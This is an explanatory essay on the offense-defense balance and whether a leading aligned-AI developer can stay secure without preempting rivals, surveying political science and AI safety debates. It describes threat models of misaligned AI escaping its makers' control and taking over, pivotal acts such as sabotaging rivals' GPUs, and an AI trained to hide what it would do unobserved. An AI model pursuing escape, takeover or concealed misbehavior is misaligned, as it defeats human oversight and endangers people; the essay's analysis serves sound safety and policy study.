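# Offense-Defense Balance and Whether an AI Leader Can Be Secure Without Preemption

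## The argument and the terms it uses

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Political scientists developed the idea to explain why war is more likely in some periods than in others. People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have since used it to ask whether the developer or state with the most capable AI can be safe while others catch up, or has to stop them first.

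Suppose one company, the leader, has the most capable AI in the world. Its AI is aligned, meaning it pursues the goals its developers and users intend. The leader expects several followers, which are other companies and states, to match it within eight months, and it cannot see inside their training runs. One of their systems may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such a system could escape its makers' control and act alone, and it would then count as a follower itself. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants is also a danger, because it will carry out an attack if the owner orders one.

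The leader has to decide what to do with the eight months. A common argument makes the decision turn on the offense-defense balance:

1. Followers will reach the leader's level of capability, and the leader cannot count on all of their systems being aligned.
2. The leader can put its own AI to defensive work, both before the followers arrive and afterwards.
3. If defense is easier than offense at that level, this work is enough. The leader hardens the world against attack and tolerates the followers.
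4. If offense is easier, no affordable amount of defensive work is enough, and any follower stays dangerous for as long as it exists. The leader either prevents followers from reaching the capability or stays exposed.
5. So the leader can be secure without preemption only if defense is easier.

Hardening means making likely targets resistant to attack in advance, whoever the attacker is. Examples include repairing flawed software and stocking protective masks. A hospital with sound software is safer from criminals, hostile states and rogue AI, so the leader doesn't need to know which follower might attack. The work is slow, though, because the leader doesn't own most of the targets.

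Preemption means stopping others by force, sabotage or coercion before they have a dangerous AI. Wrecking a rival's data center would count, and so would threatening a government until it shuts one down. A treaty that the followers join freely would not count. This leaves a gap between the fourth premise and the conclusion, because some prevention is voluntary. An extreme form of preemption is what the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, one large action that prevents everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

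In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1998) applied this reasoning to states that expect a rival to overtake them. Where defense is strong, a declining state can still protect itself after its decline, so it has no need to attack while it is ahead, and an attack would probably fail anyway. Where conquest is easy, the state has more to fear from waiting and can also overrun the rising rival more easily. Van Evera calls such a war preventive and reserves "preemptive" for a war that a state starts to gain the advantage of striking first. In his terms, preemption against AI rivals is mostly prevention.

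*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes 2022) is pessimistic about defense. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do whatever a capable person can. Byrnes argues that good AGIs would in many scenarios fail to stop bad ones, and that better cybersecurity or global coordination is unlikely to change this. That may leave only extreme measures: forcibly preventing anyone from creating an AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that humans can no longer correct, or building defenses on a massive scale. An unfavorable offense-defense balance is only one of Byrnes's reasons. People may also distrust the good AGIs too much to let them act, or the defenders may run short of resources. Either could leave a leader exposed even where defense is technically easy, so the third premise needs qualification.

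The argument also depends on what "secure" means. In the weakest sense, it means that some people and institutions would survive any attack a follower could make, even if many cities would not. A stronger sense rules out catastrophe, so that no attack kills a large share of humanity or puts an AI in charge, though smaller attacks still happen, as crimes and small wars do now. The strongest sense also requires the leader to keep its lead. Defense does little to ensure this, because a follower could overtake the leader through peaceful research without attacking anyone. A leader unwilling to accept that would have to hold others back however easy defense became. The offense-defense balance therefore matters most to a leader who wants to rule out catastrophe and can accept being overtaken. Even that leader has some reason to care about its lead, because a premise about defense at equal capability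 does not cover an attacker that has pulled far ahead.

### Measuring attack against defense

Robert Jervis gave the offense-defense balance its best-known definition in a 1978 article that Van Evera calls the classic work on the topic. According to Jervis, offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He also put the comparison in terms of money, asking whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack.

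*Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones 2001) describes a version of the offense-defense balance based only on cost. The balance is the amount a state must invest in offense to offset an adversary's investment in defense. Current technology determines the balance, which has a single value worldwide. Lynn-Jones imagines measuring it at an army training ground. A defending commander gets a fixed sum to buy any conventional weapons and troops at current prices, and has to hold a position. The attacking commander gets more and more money until the attack succeeds in, say, 90 percent of trials. The amount the attacker needed is the balance for that year, and repeating the exercise in later years would show whether technology is shifting it toward offense or defense.

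Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, also define the balance as a ratio, the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. But they calculate it for one pair of states at a time, and they count geography and nationalism as well as technology. They also assume that both sides choose their forces and strategy as well as they can, so a badly led army's performance is not evidence about the balance.

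Suppose a defender has spent $10 billion on the forces that hold a border. If an attacker needs to spend $30 billion to break through, the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's is three to one, and defense has the advantage. If $5 billion is enough, the ratio is one to two, and offense has the advantage.

Who wins depends on the leader's and followers' wealth and the number of followers, as well as on the ratio. At a ratio of one to two, a follower that spends $10 billion on offense forces the leader to spend $20 billion on defense, which a leader with $100 billion can afford. Ten such followers, each needing a separate defense, would force it to spend $200 billion, which is more than it has. The fourth premise therefore requires a ratio that favors offense so heavily, or so many followers, that the leader's greater wealth cannot cover its defense.

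The word "dominance" is best used sparingly. Lynn-Jones would reserve it for very large advantages. In that strict sense, a conflict is offense-dominant only when an attacker succeeds with clearly fewer resources than the defender has. Van Evera thinks conquest is almost never easier than defense, and so uses "offense dominant" to mean only that conquest is easier than usual. This matters when applying Van Evera's conclusions to AI, because conditions that are "offense dominant" in this looser sense can still favor the defender.

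### The advantage of striking first

Jervis distinguished the cost of forces from whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow. The two often go together, but not always. Suppose a fortress costs a third as much as the army needed to storm it, but takes a week to man. Defense is cheaper, yet an attacker who arrives on the second day can take the fortress before it is fully manned. Lynn-Jones notes that Glaser and Kaufmann leave first-move advantages out of the offense-defense balance for this sort of reason.

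Like the fortress, the leader with eight months may be able to repair the world's software at modest cost and still lose to a system that attacks before the repairs are in place. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) describes two ways an AI might try to take over, which differ in how much time defenders have. In one, the AI first spreads through the economy as an ordinary product and later launches a coordinated strike. In the other, it launches a "blitz" before anyone has deployed it, using weaknesses that already exist, so even cheap defenses help only if they are already in place.

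The cost ratio still affects how much a change of lead matters. Van Evera illustrates this with a state that goes from twice its rival's strength to half. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, neither state can conquer the other before or after the change. If an attacker needs only one and a half times as much, the first state can conquer its rival before the change and be conquered by it afterward. A leader that expected to fall behind a follower would be tempted to preempt in the second case but not in the first.

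### Whether the concept is too vague

Jack Levy, another political scientist, objected in 1984 that the concept was too vague to be useful. Writers had used it to mean the ease of taking territory, the relative cost of forces, the character of particular weapons and the incentive to strike first. A claim that is true for one of these meanings may be false or empty for another. Later critics raised a similar objection to Van Evera's version, which also includes military doctrine, alliances and the popularity of governments. They said that such a broad measure makes the claim "war is more likely when conquest is easy" nearly true by definition.

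The best reply concedes part of the objection. Lynn-Jones concludes that scholars should accept that there are several offense-defense balances and stop looking for a single one. One can then ask how hard it is for a particular attacker to achieve a particular objective against a particular defender in one kind of conflict. That question is narrow enough to answer, though the answer is often conditional. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, apply criteria from Glaser and Kaufmann to drones in the defense of Taiwan. Even in this narrow case, the advantage they find for the defender depends on cheap procurement, resilient production and changes in doctrine.

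Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the same AI system can favor offense in one domain and defense in another. Because the attacker chooses the domain, the third premise holds only if defense is easier in every kind of conflict through which a follower could do decisive harm. The fourth holds if offense is easier in even one of them. The balance is also a matter of degree, and the premises don't cover intermediate cases. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states fare best when defense is strong and worst when the balance is intermediate, rather than when offense is strongest.

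In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin ask whether aligned AI could defend the world against a hostile AI capable of taking it over. They conclude that the offense-defense balance remains uncertain, so an existential threat could persist even after someone has solved alignment. They recommend layers of imperfect defenses, each meant to catch what the others miss.

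Uncertainty about the offense-defense balance is dangerous in itself because states act on the balance they believe exists. Van Evera finds that states perceive offense dominance more often than it occurs. Before 1914, Europe's governments expected short, decisive wars and felt pressure to move first, but the war showed how much trenches and machine guns strengthened defense. An AI leader that made the same mistake would attack followers it could have coexisted with. The opposite mistake, tolerating a follower that then kills most people, would be worse, so the argument for preemption remains persuasive even to people unsure of the balance.

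### Conquest and destruction

The definitions from political science assume an attacker who wants territory. The attacker needs most of the territory intact, because ruined factories and dead workers produce nothing to cover the cost of the war. After the battle, it must also hold the territory against people who resist. In Lynn-Jones's account of Van Evera's list, popular government favors defense because its citizens can organize guerrilla war.

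If a misaligned AI's goals do not depend on people, farmland or cities, it can use weapons that ruin them, and it does not need an occupation that people could resist. A defender who stops nineteen attacks in twenty will usually win a war for territory, but will lose if a single successful attack kills most of the population.

But the AI would itself depend on chips and electricity. Until machines can mine, build and repair without human help, an attack that wrecks industry also wrecks whatever keeps the AI running. The AI therefore has reason to seize industry instead of destroying it, which brings back some of the conqueror's difficulties. How long this restraint would last depends largely on progress in robotics, and it would not apply to an AI that gave no weight to its own survival.

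### Four questions for each kind of conflict

Software, pathogens, missiles and drones differ enough that each needs its own reckoning. Four questions bring out the differences that matter to the leader.

1. What must the attacker achieve? Theft, disruption, conquest and extermination call for different means, and a defense can be excellent against one and useless against another.

2. Can the defender cover every point? After bombing Margaret Thatcher's hotel in Brighton in 1984, the IRA told her that it had to be lucky only once and she would have to be lucky always. Corsi and colleagues see the same asymmetry in AI, where exploiting one existing weakness takes less planning than a comprehensive defense. If the weak points are few enough and repairs last, however, a defender can finish the job, and in the models of *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* growing investment on both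 sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

3. Who has to act? Corsi and colleagues treat society as a whole as the defender, which fits most of what a leader would want to protect. Its AI may write a repair in an hour that a water company takes a year to install.

4. How cheap and how visible is an attack? The price sets how many followers can try. Visibility sets how much warning the defender gets, and whether it can threaten to retaliate. An intruder who needs weeks inside a network has to stay hidden the whole time, and the defender has to notice only once. A weapon that works within minutes of its release, from a source nobody can trace, gives the defender no such chance.

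## The 2022 dispute over whether an aligned head start is enough

On June 5, 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin* on the forum LessWrong. It lists reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, and most of the list is about how hard alignment is. A few points deal with what developers would have to do with an aligned AGI if they managed to build one, and much of the later argument about preemption stems from those points.

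Yudkowsky begins with how quickly others would catch up to the leader. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that AI runs on, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Weaker groups with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power will then gain the ability too. If every large developer agreed to hold back, that would only delay this spread, unless progress in both chips and algorithms stopped completely worldwide.

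A safe but weak AI would therefore be no help. Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. While only one or a few developers have AGI, they must use it for a pivotal act. His usual example, which he doesn't advocate, is burning all the world's GPUs. He offers it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be.

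Yudkowsky also denies that there are any "pivotal weak acts", actions that an AI too weak to be dangerous could take to keep everyone else from building a deadly one. An AI able to shut down every rival project could also kill everyone, and only its design would keep it from doing so. A leader that chooses preemption therefore risks causing extinction itself. The leader also cannot practice first, because people would notice a failed attempt to burn the GPUs.

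In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. He would accept an AGI that performs the pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Shelters would not be enough for a leader to meet this bar if, as Yudkowsky expects, a capable misaligned AI would leave no survivors, for instance by using nanotechnology to kill everyone at the same moment.

Even so, the list goes straight from the arrival of followers to the need to stop them. It omits the possibility that the leader's aligned AI could protect people from a follower's misaligned one. Readers discussed this possibility in the comments.

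### Byrnes and Shulman

Steven Byrnes agreed with nearly everything in the list and added two claims that seemed to need stating openly. The first is that only drastic acts, such as preventing the hostile system from being built, can defend against an out-of-control AGI bent on killing everyone, even with the help of an equally or more capable aligned AGI. Byrnes cited "gray goo" (tiny machines that copy themselves without limit) and "lots of other things". The second is that within years of the first dangerous AGI, a great many people will be able to afford the computing power for one. Byrnes guessed that a single GPU might already be fast enough for human-level AGI and that only the right learning algorithm was missing.

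Each claim rules out a different way to avoid disaster. If good defenses existed, DeepMind's aligned AI could protect the world from a misaligned one that Meta built a year later. If few developers could afford to build AGI, they might reach an agreement, perhaps after a near-disaster frightened them.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied the strategic effects of advanced AI, disputed both claims. Nvidia's A100, a leading chip of the time, may have matched the brain in operations per second, but it had only 80 gigabytes of memory, probably orders of magnitude less per operation than a brain has, so a developer would have to connect a number of them.

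In his reply about defense, Shulman argues that a leader could go through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, if its AI is robustly aligned or can improve its alignment as fast as its capabilities. The leader would emerge with far better technology than anyone else. It could then send self-copying industry into space and build enough hardware to block attacks on humans by nuclear weapons, pathogens, robots or nanotechnology. As its robot factories multiplied, they would also design factories that multiply faster, so by the time physical limits slowed the expansion, it would be too late for followers to catch up.

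None of this requires the leader to enter another state's territory. Shulman conceded that the Outer Space Treaty makes seizing resources in space legally questionable, but thought the public would accept commercial use of asteroids. The leader could also persuade other developers or trade with them. The plan would fail if physics allowed a weapon that no amount of hardware could stop, such as one that made the vacuum of space collapse. Current science gives little reason to expect such a weapon, and the leader would be the first to learn whether one is possible.

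In his answer, Shulman says little about the offense-defense balance between equally capable sides. He argues that the leader is safe because it makes its temporary lead permanent, so followers never become its equals. This contradicts the premise that followers will catch up, and leaves open what would happen if they did. Everyone else would also have to trust the leader a great deal. Another commenter observed that an aligned AI trying to save the world would probably begin much as a misaligned one would, by acquiring power and building self-replicating machines. A government that could not tell the two apart would have its own reason to strike first.

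The value of a head start depends on how fast AI is improving. A participant in a later forum discussion estimated that in a fast, software-driven intelligence explosion, a six-month lead would give the leader about a million times as much effective computing power as its followers. That might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. But the participant expected followers to get roughly equal AI once the explosion ended, so the leader would need to have turned its advantage into factories and defenses by then.

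Byrnes replied to Shulman that a developer might not let its aligned AI do what defense requires. A developer careful enough to have aligned its AI will also be careful about using it, and may ask it only for high benchmark scores and ideas for treating cancer. If the developer asks what to do next, an honest AI may propose improving itself until it can think of every way to destroy the world, and then of a defense against each. In Byrnes's scenario, the managers refuse, at least for now, and Meta's AI kills everyone a few months later. One commenter found this implausible because people who had managed something as hard as alignment would understand why they had to run the aligned AI.

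Both are guesses about the temperament of executives who may not have been hired yet. Byrnes made a more solid point, that an AI can't fix every security hole in the computers of a military or a power grid company unless that organization gives it full control of them. These organizations may well hesitate to do that when they have only someone else's word that the AI is aligned.

A third participant proposed something more modest than Shulman's expansion into space. The leader would give other developers a safe design, and its AI would watch for pathogens and other weapons, locally and within the law. Byrnes replied that with enough developers, one would almost certainly reject the design, and that watching all the world's computers would probably mean hacking into secret military laboratories. The third participant asked whether every country had to cooperate for one country to survive.

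They also disagreed about how an attack would unfold. Byrnes pointed out that attacks can reinforce one another, as when a blackout during an epidemic stops factories from making protective equipment. The other participant doubted that an attacker could kill nearly everyone by combining methods, since there were probably too few that could reliably kill even a tenth of humanity. Repeating one method would bring diminishing returns, because the survivors would be the resistant, the careful and the hard to reach. Byrnes admitted that the balance in biological and nuclear war was not obvious, and was much less sure that a pivotal act was necessary than that people needed to work out whether it was.

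### One act, a long process or a race to strike

A comment on *The thing where it keeps being literally him doing this stuff* complains that most LessWrong readers would have found it obvious that if many people deploy AGI, at least one of them will destroy the world. It says they still avoided Yudkowsky's conclusion that one of the first developers must find a fast way to stop AGI from spreading.

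Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thought they were right to avoid it. He had already argued that the case for forcibly shutting down all other AGI projects is flawed, and that an institution harms itself by advocating it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he added that the world could reach the same outcome through a series of steps that are all within the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable. His example was an "AI immune system". Yudkowsky replied that such a system would need at least some steps outside the window.

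*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* recommends the term "AI defense system" over "pivotal act". The term leaves open what the defense consists of but makes clear that the aligned AI has to be capable enough to take part in it. It suits a leader who has not yet chosen between hardening and preemption, but it also makes it easier to avoid saying who would have to be coerced.

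Someone else may act while the leader is still deciding. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) describes a scenario in which a growing number of AGIs all obey their owners. Any owner can order an AGI to hide, build self-replicating factories, improve its own intelligence and attack when it is ready. The essay compares this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has reason to attack whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody did. The first to attack probably wins. The leader would also find it difficult to preempt, because early AGIs might have to rely on sabotaging rivals' software and then monitoring everyone, which could fail or escalate to nuclear war.

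A commenter objected that these claims conflict. If the first attack wins, a pivotal act is feasible, because a winning attack that keeps others from building AGI is a pivotal act. The reply accepted that the same capabilities serve both purposes but shifted the concern to who would use them. Decent owners hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst owner is likely to move first. If this is right, the advantage of striking first matters more than the long-run cost of defense.

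### Tyre's conditions for preemption

Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, asks what would have to be true of a war between AIs for Yudkowsky's conclusion to follow. On Tyre's account preemption is needed if there is some way of fighting that meets both of these conditions:

1. Offense has the advantage, or a small advantage in intelligence makes up for a large disadvantage in resources.
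2. An attacker can develop and use the weapon cheaply or quietly.

To explain the part about intelligence, Tyre imagines two AIs that each command a fleet of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other 150, and asks how many more drones the duller AI needs to fight on equal terms. If it needs only a few percent more, resources decide the war, and humans are safe for a while because they start out owning most of the factories. If it needs a thousand times as many, even a slightly smarter opponent is deadly. A leader could benefit from such a large advantage as long as it stayed ahead, but would be in great danger as soon as a follower passed it.

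The second condition matters because governments can ban weapons that are expensive and hard to hide. Nuclear weapons require scarce uranium and a complicated industry, which helps explain why only about nine states have them. But Tyre doesn't expect bans to work well against AI-designed weapons, because governments would have to predict each new weapon in time to ban it. If humanity could do that, it could ban AGI instead.

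Tyre adds that a favorable balance might not last, because each new generation of AI scientists and engineers would make new technologies possible within months. Defenders also benefit from new technology, as when navies countered cannon with ironclad ships and submarines with convoys. Tyre suggests that superintelligent opponents might foresee the whole sequence of measures and countermeasures and build only what still works at the end.

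Defenders could also lose more slowly. If every kind of fighting favored defenders and the side with more resources, a smarter AI could spend months or years getting rich by trading stocks, selling better products or making faster progress in AI research. Patching software and stockpiling masks would not stop it from earning money, and it would attack once it had more resources as well as more intelligence.

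### How the attacker's choice of domain raises the risk

Tyre thinks both conditions will probably hold, because the attacker chooses the domain. Tyre calls this adverse selection and applies it to intelligence as well as offense. A smarter AI needs only one domain where intelligence outweighs resources, and can use what it gains there to win in the others.

Small risks in separate domains can add up to a large total risk. Suppose a defender must protect ten domains, including software, pathogens and drones, and each defense has an independent 5 percent chance of failing. The chance that all ten hold is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, so there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one fails. To reduce that total to 5 percent, the defender would have to cut the risk in each domain to about half a percent.

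The numbers are invented, and they hold only if the attacker knows which defense has failed. If it has to guess and gets only one try before the defender notices, its chance of success falls from 40 percent to 5 percent. The chance rises again if the attacker can probe quietly, or if many followers each make a different guess.

The failures may not be independent either. A government that distrusts AI could leave every defense unfinished, and a flaw in the leader's own AI could weaken all of them. If the ten defenses always stood or fell together, the chance of any failure would be 5 percent. Whether this is good news depends on how many domains the attacker has to win:

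| Domains the attacker must win | Chance if failures are independent | Chance if all defenses fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 1% | 5% |

Compared with the simple calculation, shared causes of failure make the defender safer when the attacker needs only one victory, but more than four times as likely to lose when the attacker needs three. A leader in the latter position should avoid relying on a single AI model or agency for everything.

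The defender can also add layers within each domain. An extra layer that stops four of every five attacks that get past the others would reduce the risk in that domain from 5 percent to 1 percent. Across ten independent domains, the chance of at least one failure would drop from 40 percent to about 10 percent.

### From one victory to winning outright

History offers some evidence that one victory is often not enough. Tyre relays a reader's objection that few weapons have ever strongly favored offense, and that adverse selection would have led people to expect Russia to crush Ukraine, since Russia could choose among many ways to attack. German submarines severely restricted Allied shipping in the Atlantic during the First World War, but winning there would not have won the war.

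Tyre is unsure what to make of these cases and suggests two explanations. The first is that aggressors usually want to take what their victims have, so they rarely try to annihilate them. Russia, for example, has nuclear weapons that could destroy Ukraine but has not used them. The second is that hopelessly one-sided wars tend not to happen or not to last, so people remember the evenly matched ones. The first explanation is better because it predicts that adverse selection should matter when an attacker is willing to destroy what it cannot take, while the second could explain away almost any shortage of examples.

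The 2025 analysis by Otto and SammyDMartin develops adverse selection into what they call the single domain theorem, which says that the whole defense fails if offense can win in just one domain that is sufficient for takeover. The theorem's implications depend mostly on which domains are sufficient. Breaking into every bank would cause chaos without putting an AI in charge, and killing people with a pathogen would not keep power stations running. AI Impacts, a research group, similarly argues that if everyone dropped dead at once, as Yudkowsky pictures, an AI that still depended on human industry would probably lose too. For now, then, few domains are sufficient for an AI that aims to survive.

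Takeover may also get harder as technology advances. A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* points out that inventing a gun does not make anyone very powerful if other people can have guns too. It argues that by the time small groups can build very smart AIs, the world will already be full of them, and many will have a stake in preventing a takeover. This is a good reason to worry less about a latecomer conquering the world. It is less reassuring about a latecomer who only wants to destroy, since having a gun does not protect the owner from being shot.

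### The case for tolerating followers

In December 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, described a strategy that doesn't depend on any single act. He hopes that at any given time cautious AI developers together have the power to contain incautious ones. They can do this by stopping the deployment of misaligned AI, or by preventing a misaligned AI that is already running from causing a catastrophe.

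Part of the plan is defensive deployment, in which cautious developers put safe AI into wide use as soon as they are confident in it. The aim is that by the time a dangerous system of similar power appears, safe AIs have already patched many of the security holes it would have used, and it has to compete with them for money and allies. Safe AIs also help with alignment research, testing other systems for danger, and monitoring.

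Karnofsky's plan includes worldwide monitoring for dangerous AI projects, and in a dire situation governments might have to take drastic action on limited information. He compares this with American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons, which could range from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare and military attack. These are forms of preemption, and Karnofsky keeps them as options, though defensive deployment might make them rarer.

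The plan also depends on the cautious developers being right that their own AI is aligned. Training an AI not to misbehave may teach it to hide what it would do when nobody could stop it, and developers will easily persuade themselves that their AI is safer than a rival's. If they are wrong, their defensive effort will have given a misaligned AI access to much of the economy.

Paul Christiano, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), gives a more theoretical reason for tolerance, which he credits to Jessica Taylor. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and the humans who control the other 99 percent are divided into 99 groups of equal size. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, then by symmetry each should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, so together the humans should expect to keep 99 percent. The essay is named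 for its assumption that humans can copy, or "steal", whatever strategy the AI would use.

Humans can do this only if they have their own AI that is about as capable and does what they want. Christiano describes ways the assumption could fail, and a critic in the comments argued that many of them arise because an AI that defers to its users' short-term wishes may lose to one that single-mindedly pursues long-term success. Users may also be unable to copy a complex strategy because they don't understand it.

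The assumption also fits trade, research and investment better than it fits attacks. In those activities, a group that does what the AI does gets the same results. But if the AI can release a deadly pathogen, 99 human groups that can also release one are no better protected, though they may be able to threaten retaliation. The AI could also ruin the food and clean air that humans need, which humans could not usefully do in return. The symmetry argument is therefore a good reason to expect that a small misaligned AI will not outgrow everyone else, but it gives little reason to expect that the AI cannot kill them.

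Christiano favors tolerance even though he considers AI dangerous. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, he accepts that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that the world may respond unproductively even if everyone agrees about the risk. He considers disempowerment much more likely than humanity killing itself with destructive physical technologies. He wants aligned AI to run factories, write software and manage militaries about as well as unaligned AI would, so that humans could hold their own against a smaller coalition that used unaligned AI freely. Aligned AI would also help negotiate agreements between laboratories and enforce the law.

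### Laws that bind only the defender

A defender who fully understands the attacker's strategy may still not be allowed to copy it. Otto and SammyDMartin point out that an aligned AI works for people whom a court can hold liable. A misaligned AI that has escaped can spread to every server it can break into, pay helpers with stolen money and manipulate anyone.

The legal limits on a defensive AI depend on who runs it. A security company can do little beyond protecting its clients' systems. A police force can act only within its own country, and only after someone has broken a law, so it could do nothing about an AI that gained power through lawful persuasion. Armies and secret services can do more, but other states may treat their actions as acts of war. An AI that ran the state could do whatever the constitution permits, if citizens were willing to trust it with that much power.

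How easily a defender can stop an attacking AI also depends on the AI's owner. If the AI has escaped against its owner's wishes, the owner will probably welcome help in shutting it down. But if the owner wants the AI to take over, or thinks the warnings are nonsense, the defender needs legal authority to overrule the owner.

Obeying the law also helps the defender, which can raise money openly, hire people, speak to the public with some credibility and call on the authorities for help. A company can also hand its AI to a government, which has more legal room to act. Legislatures can loosen the law further, but Otto and SammyDMartin warn that looser rules could themselves threaten citizens and would be hard to pass before the public understood the danger.

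## What happens to the balance when both sides become more capable

The same advances in AI that help a leader repair software will help a follower break into it. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then researchers at Oxford, argue that equal gains on both sides often don't cancel out. In their models of invasions and software flaws, growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

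A border wall illustrates how growth in both sides' resources can favor the defense. If a country walls off half its border, an invader can go through the other half, so walling off the rest much more than doubles the wall's value. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany attacked through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

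### Two measures of the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a contest success function, written F(A, D). It gives the success an attacker can expect when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. Investment can mean dollars, troops or the ability to find software flaws. Success can mean territory taken or systems broken into, and it can be partial. They build two measures of the offense-defense balance on this function:

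1. Ratio-for-success starts from the result the attacker wants. It is D divided by the smallest A that achieves that result. This is Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio turned upside down, so a larger number means that attacking is easier.
2. Success-from-a-ratio starts from a ratio of investments, such as one to one, and is the success the attacker can expect at that ratio.

Both measures can change as D grows. A single cost ratio, like the one Lynn-Jones describes, rules this out because it implies that if $3 million of offense just overcomes $1 million of defense, then $6 million just overcomes $2 million. The wall shows why doubling the defense may not exactly double the offense needed to overcome it.

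### The software model

A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker knows and the defender does not. The defender here is everyone with an interest in repairing the software. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the software has a fixed number of flaws, N, that the two sides search independently, and that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. The formula is then:

Expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

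The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed N. The fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender misses. Because the searches are independent, the defender misses, on average, the same share of the flaws the attacker finds.

With 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Effort on each side | Expected zero-days | Effort an attacker needs to expect one zero-day |
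|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | no effort is enough |

The middle column shows the attacker's success when both sides make equal efforts. It peaks when each side finds half the flaws and falls to zero when both find all of them. The last column shows how late the defender becomes safe. At an effort of 90, the defender is well past the peak, but an attacker making a ninth of that effort can still expect to find a zero-day. The attacker has to match the defender's effort only when the defender has found about 99 of the 100 flaws.

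Effort here means the capability to find flaws, so better AI counts as more effort even if budgets stay the same. If AI improves both sides' tools together, both sides move down the table.

### Why the attacker's advantage rises and falls

In the invasion model, growth on both sides also helps the attacker at first and then the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe plot it for a front with ten points, each with room for at most one unit of troops from each side. The attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. With one unit on each side, 0.8 units get through. This rises to 1.2 with two or three units on each side, then falls to 0.8 with four. With five, none get through, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker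 cannot fit more than one unit at any of them.

An attacker needs twice as many troops as the defender to break through, so the defender can hold this front with half the troops it has room for. Software offers no such margin, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that is only half repaired.

Four conditions are together enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling, though it can also occur without them:

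1. Local defense superiority means that an attack on a fully defended point achieves almost nothing.
2. Defensive saturation means that with enough investment the defender can fully defend every point.
3. Gap exploitation means that at some lower level of investment, the attacker is much stronger than the defender at one or more points and gains something there.
4. Aggregative success means that the attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

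An attacker with no resources achieves nothing. As both sides invest more, the attacker finds and exploits gaps in the defense, until the defender closes the last of them and the attacker's gains disappear. Saturation, the point where the defender has closed every gap, is the condition most open to doubt. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't expect it in missile defense, where interceptors would get in each other's way, and consider it plausible but far from certain for defensive drone swarms.

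### Adding a head start

In the model, both sides search over the same period, but a leader can start before any follower. The numbers below come from extending the formula to that case and are illustrations, not estimates.

Suppose the leader finds and writes fixes for 95 of the 100 flaws, and a follower then finds all 100. The follower has five zero-days, the flaws the leader missed. But if the owners of the affected computers install only 60 percent of the fixes, or 57, the follower can also use the 38 known flaws that remain unrepaired, for a total of 43.

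| Fixes installed | Usable flaws if the follower finds 10 | If it finds 50 | If it finds all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 57 | 4.3 | 21.5 | 43 |
| 95 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

A better AI would barely help the leader in the middle row. If it found all 100 flaws but owners still installed only 60 percent of the fixes, 40 flaws would remain open. Getting owners to install the 95 existing fixes would leave five. Patching lags in practice too. Shostack + Friends' *Vulnerability Finding* counts 1,006 flaws still unpatched among those that Anthropic's Project Glasswing found with AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, critical sectors are also held back because they need reliable tools but have no standard way to check the quality of AI tools, a constraint attackers don't face.

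The report also notes that the balance depends partly on choices about who gets access to models. A leader that gives its AI to software companies months before releasing it to the public raises D before A can catch up.

If offensive-then-defensive scaling holds, meaning that growing capabilities favor attackers at first and defenders later, a leader also needs less from preemption than the original argument suggests. Followers are most dangerous before vulnerabilities are repaired, so the leader only needs to delay them until then. Rivals might agree to such a delay without being forced.

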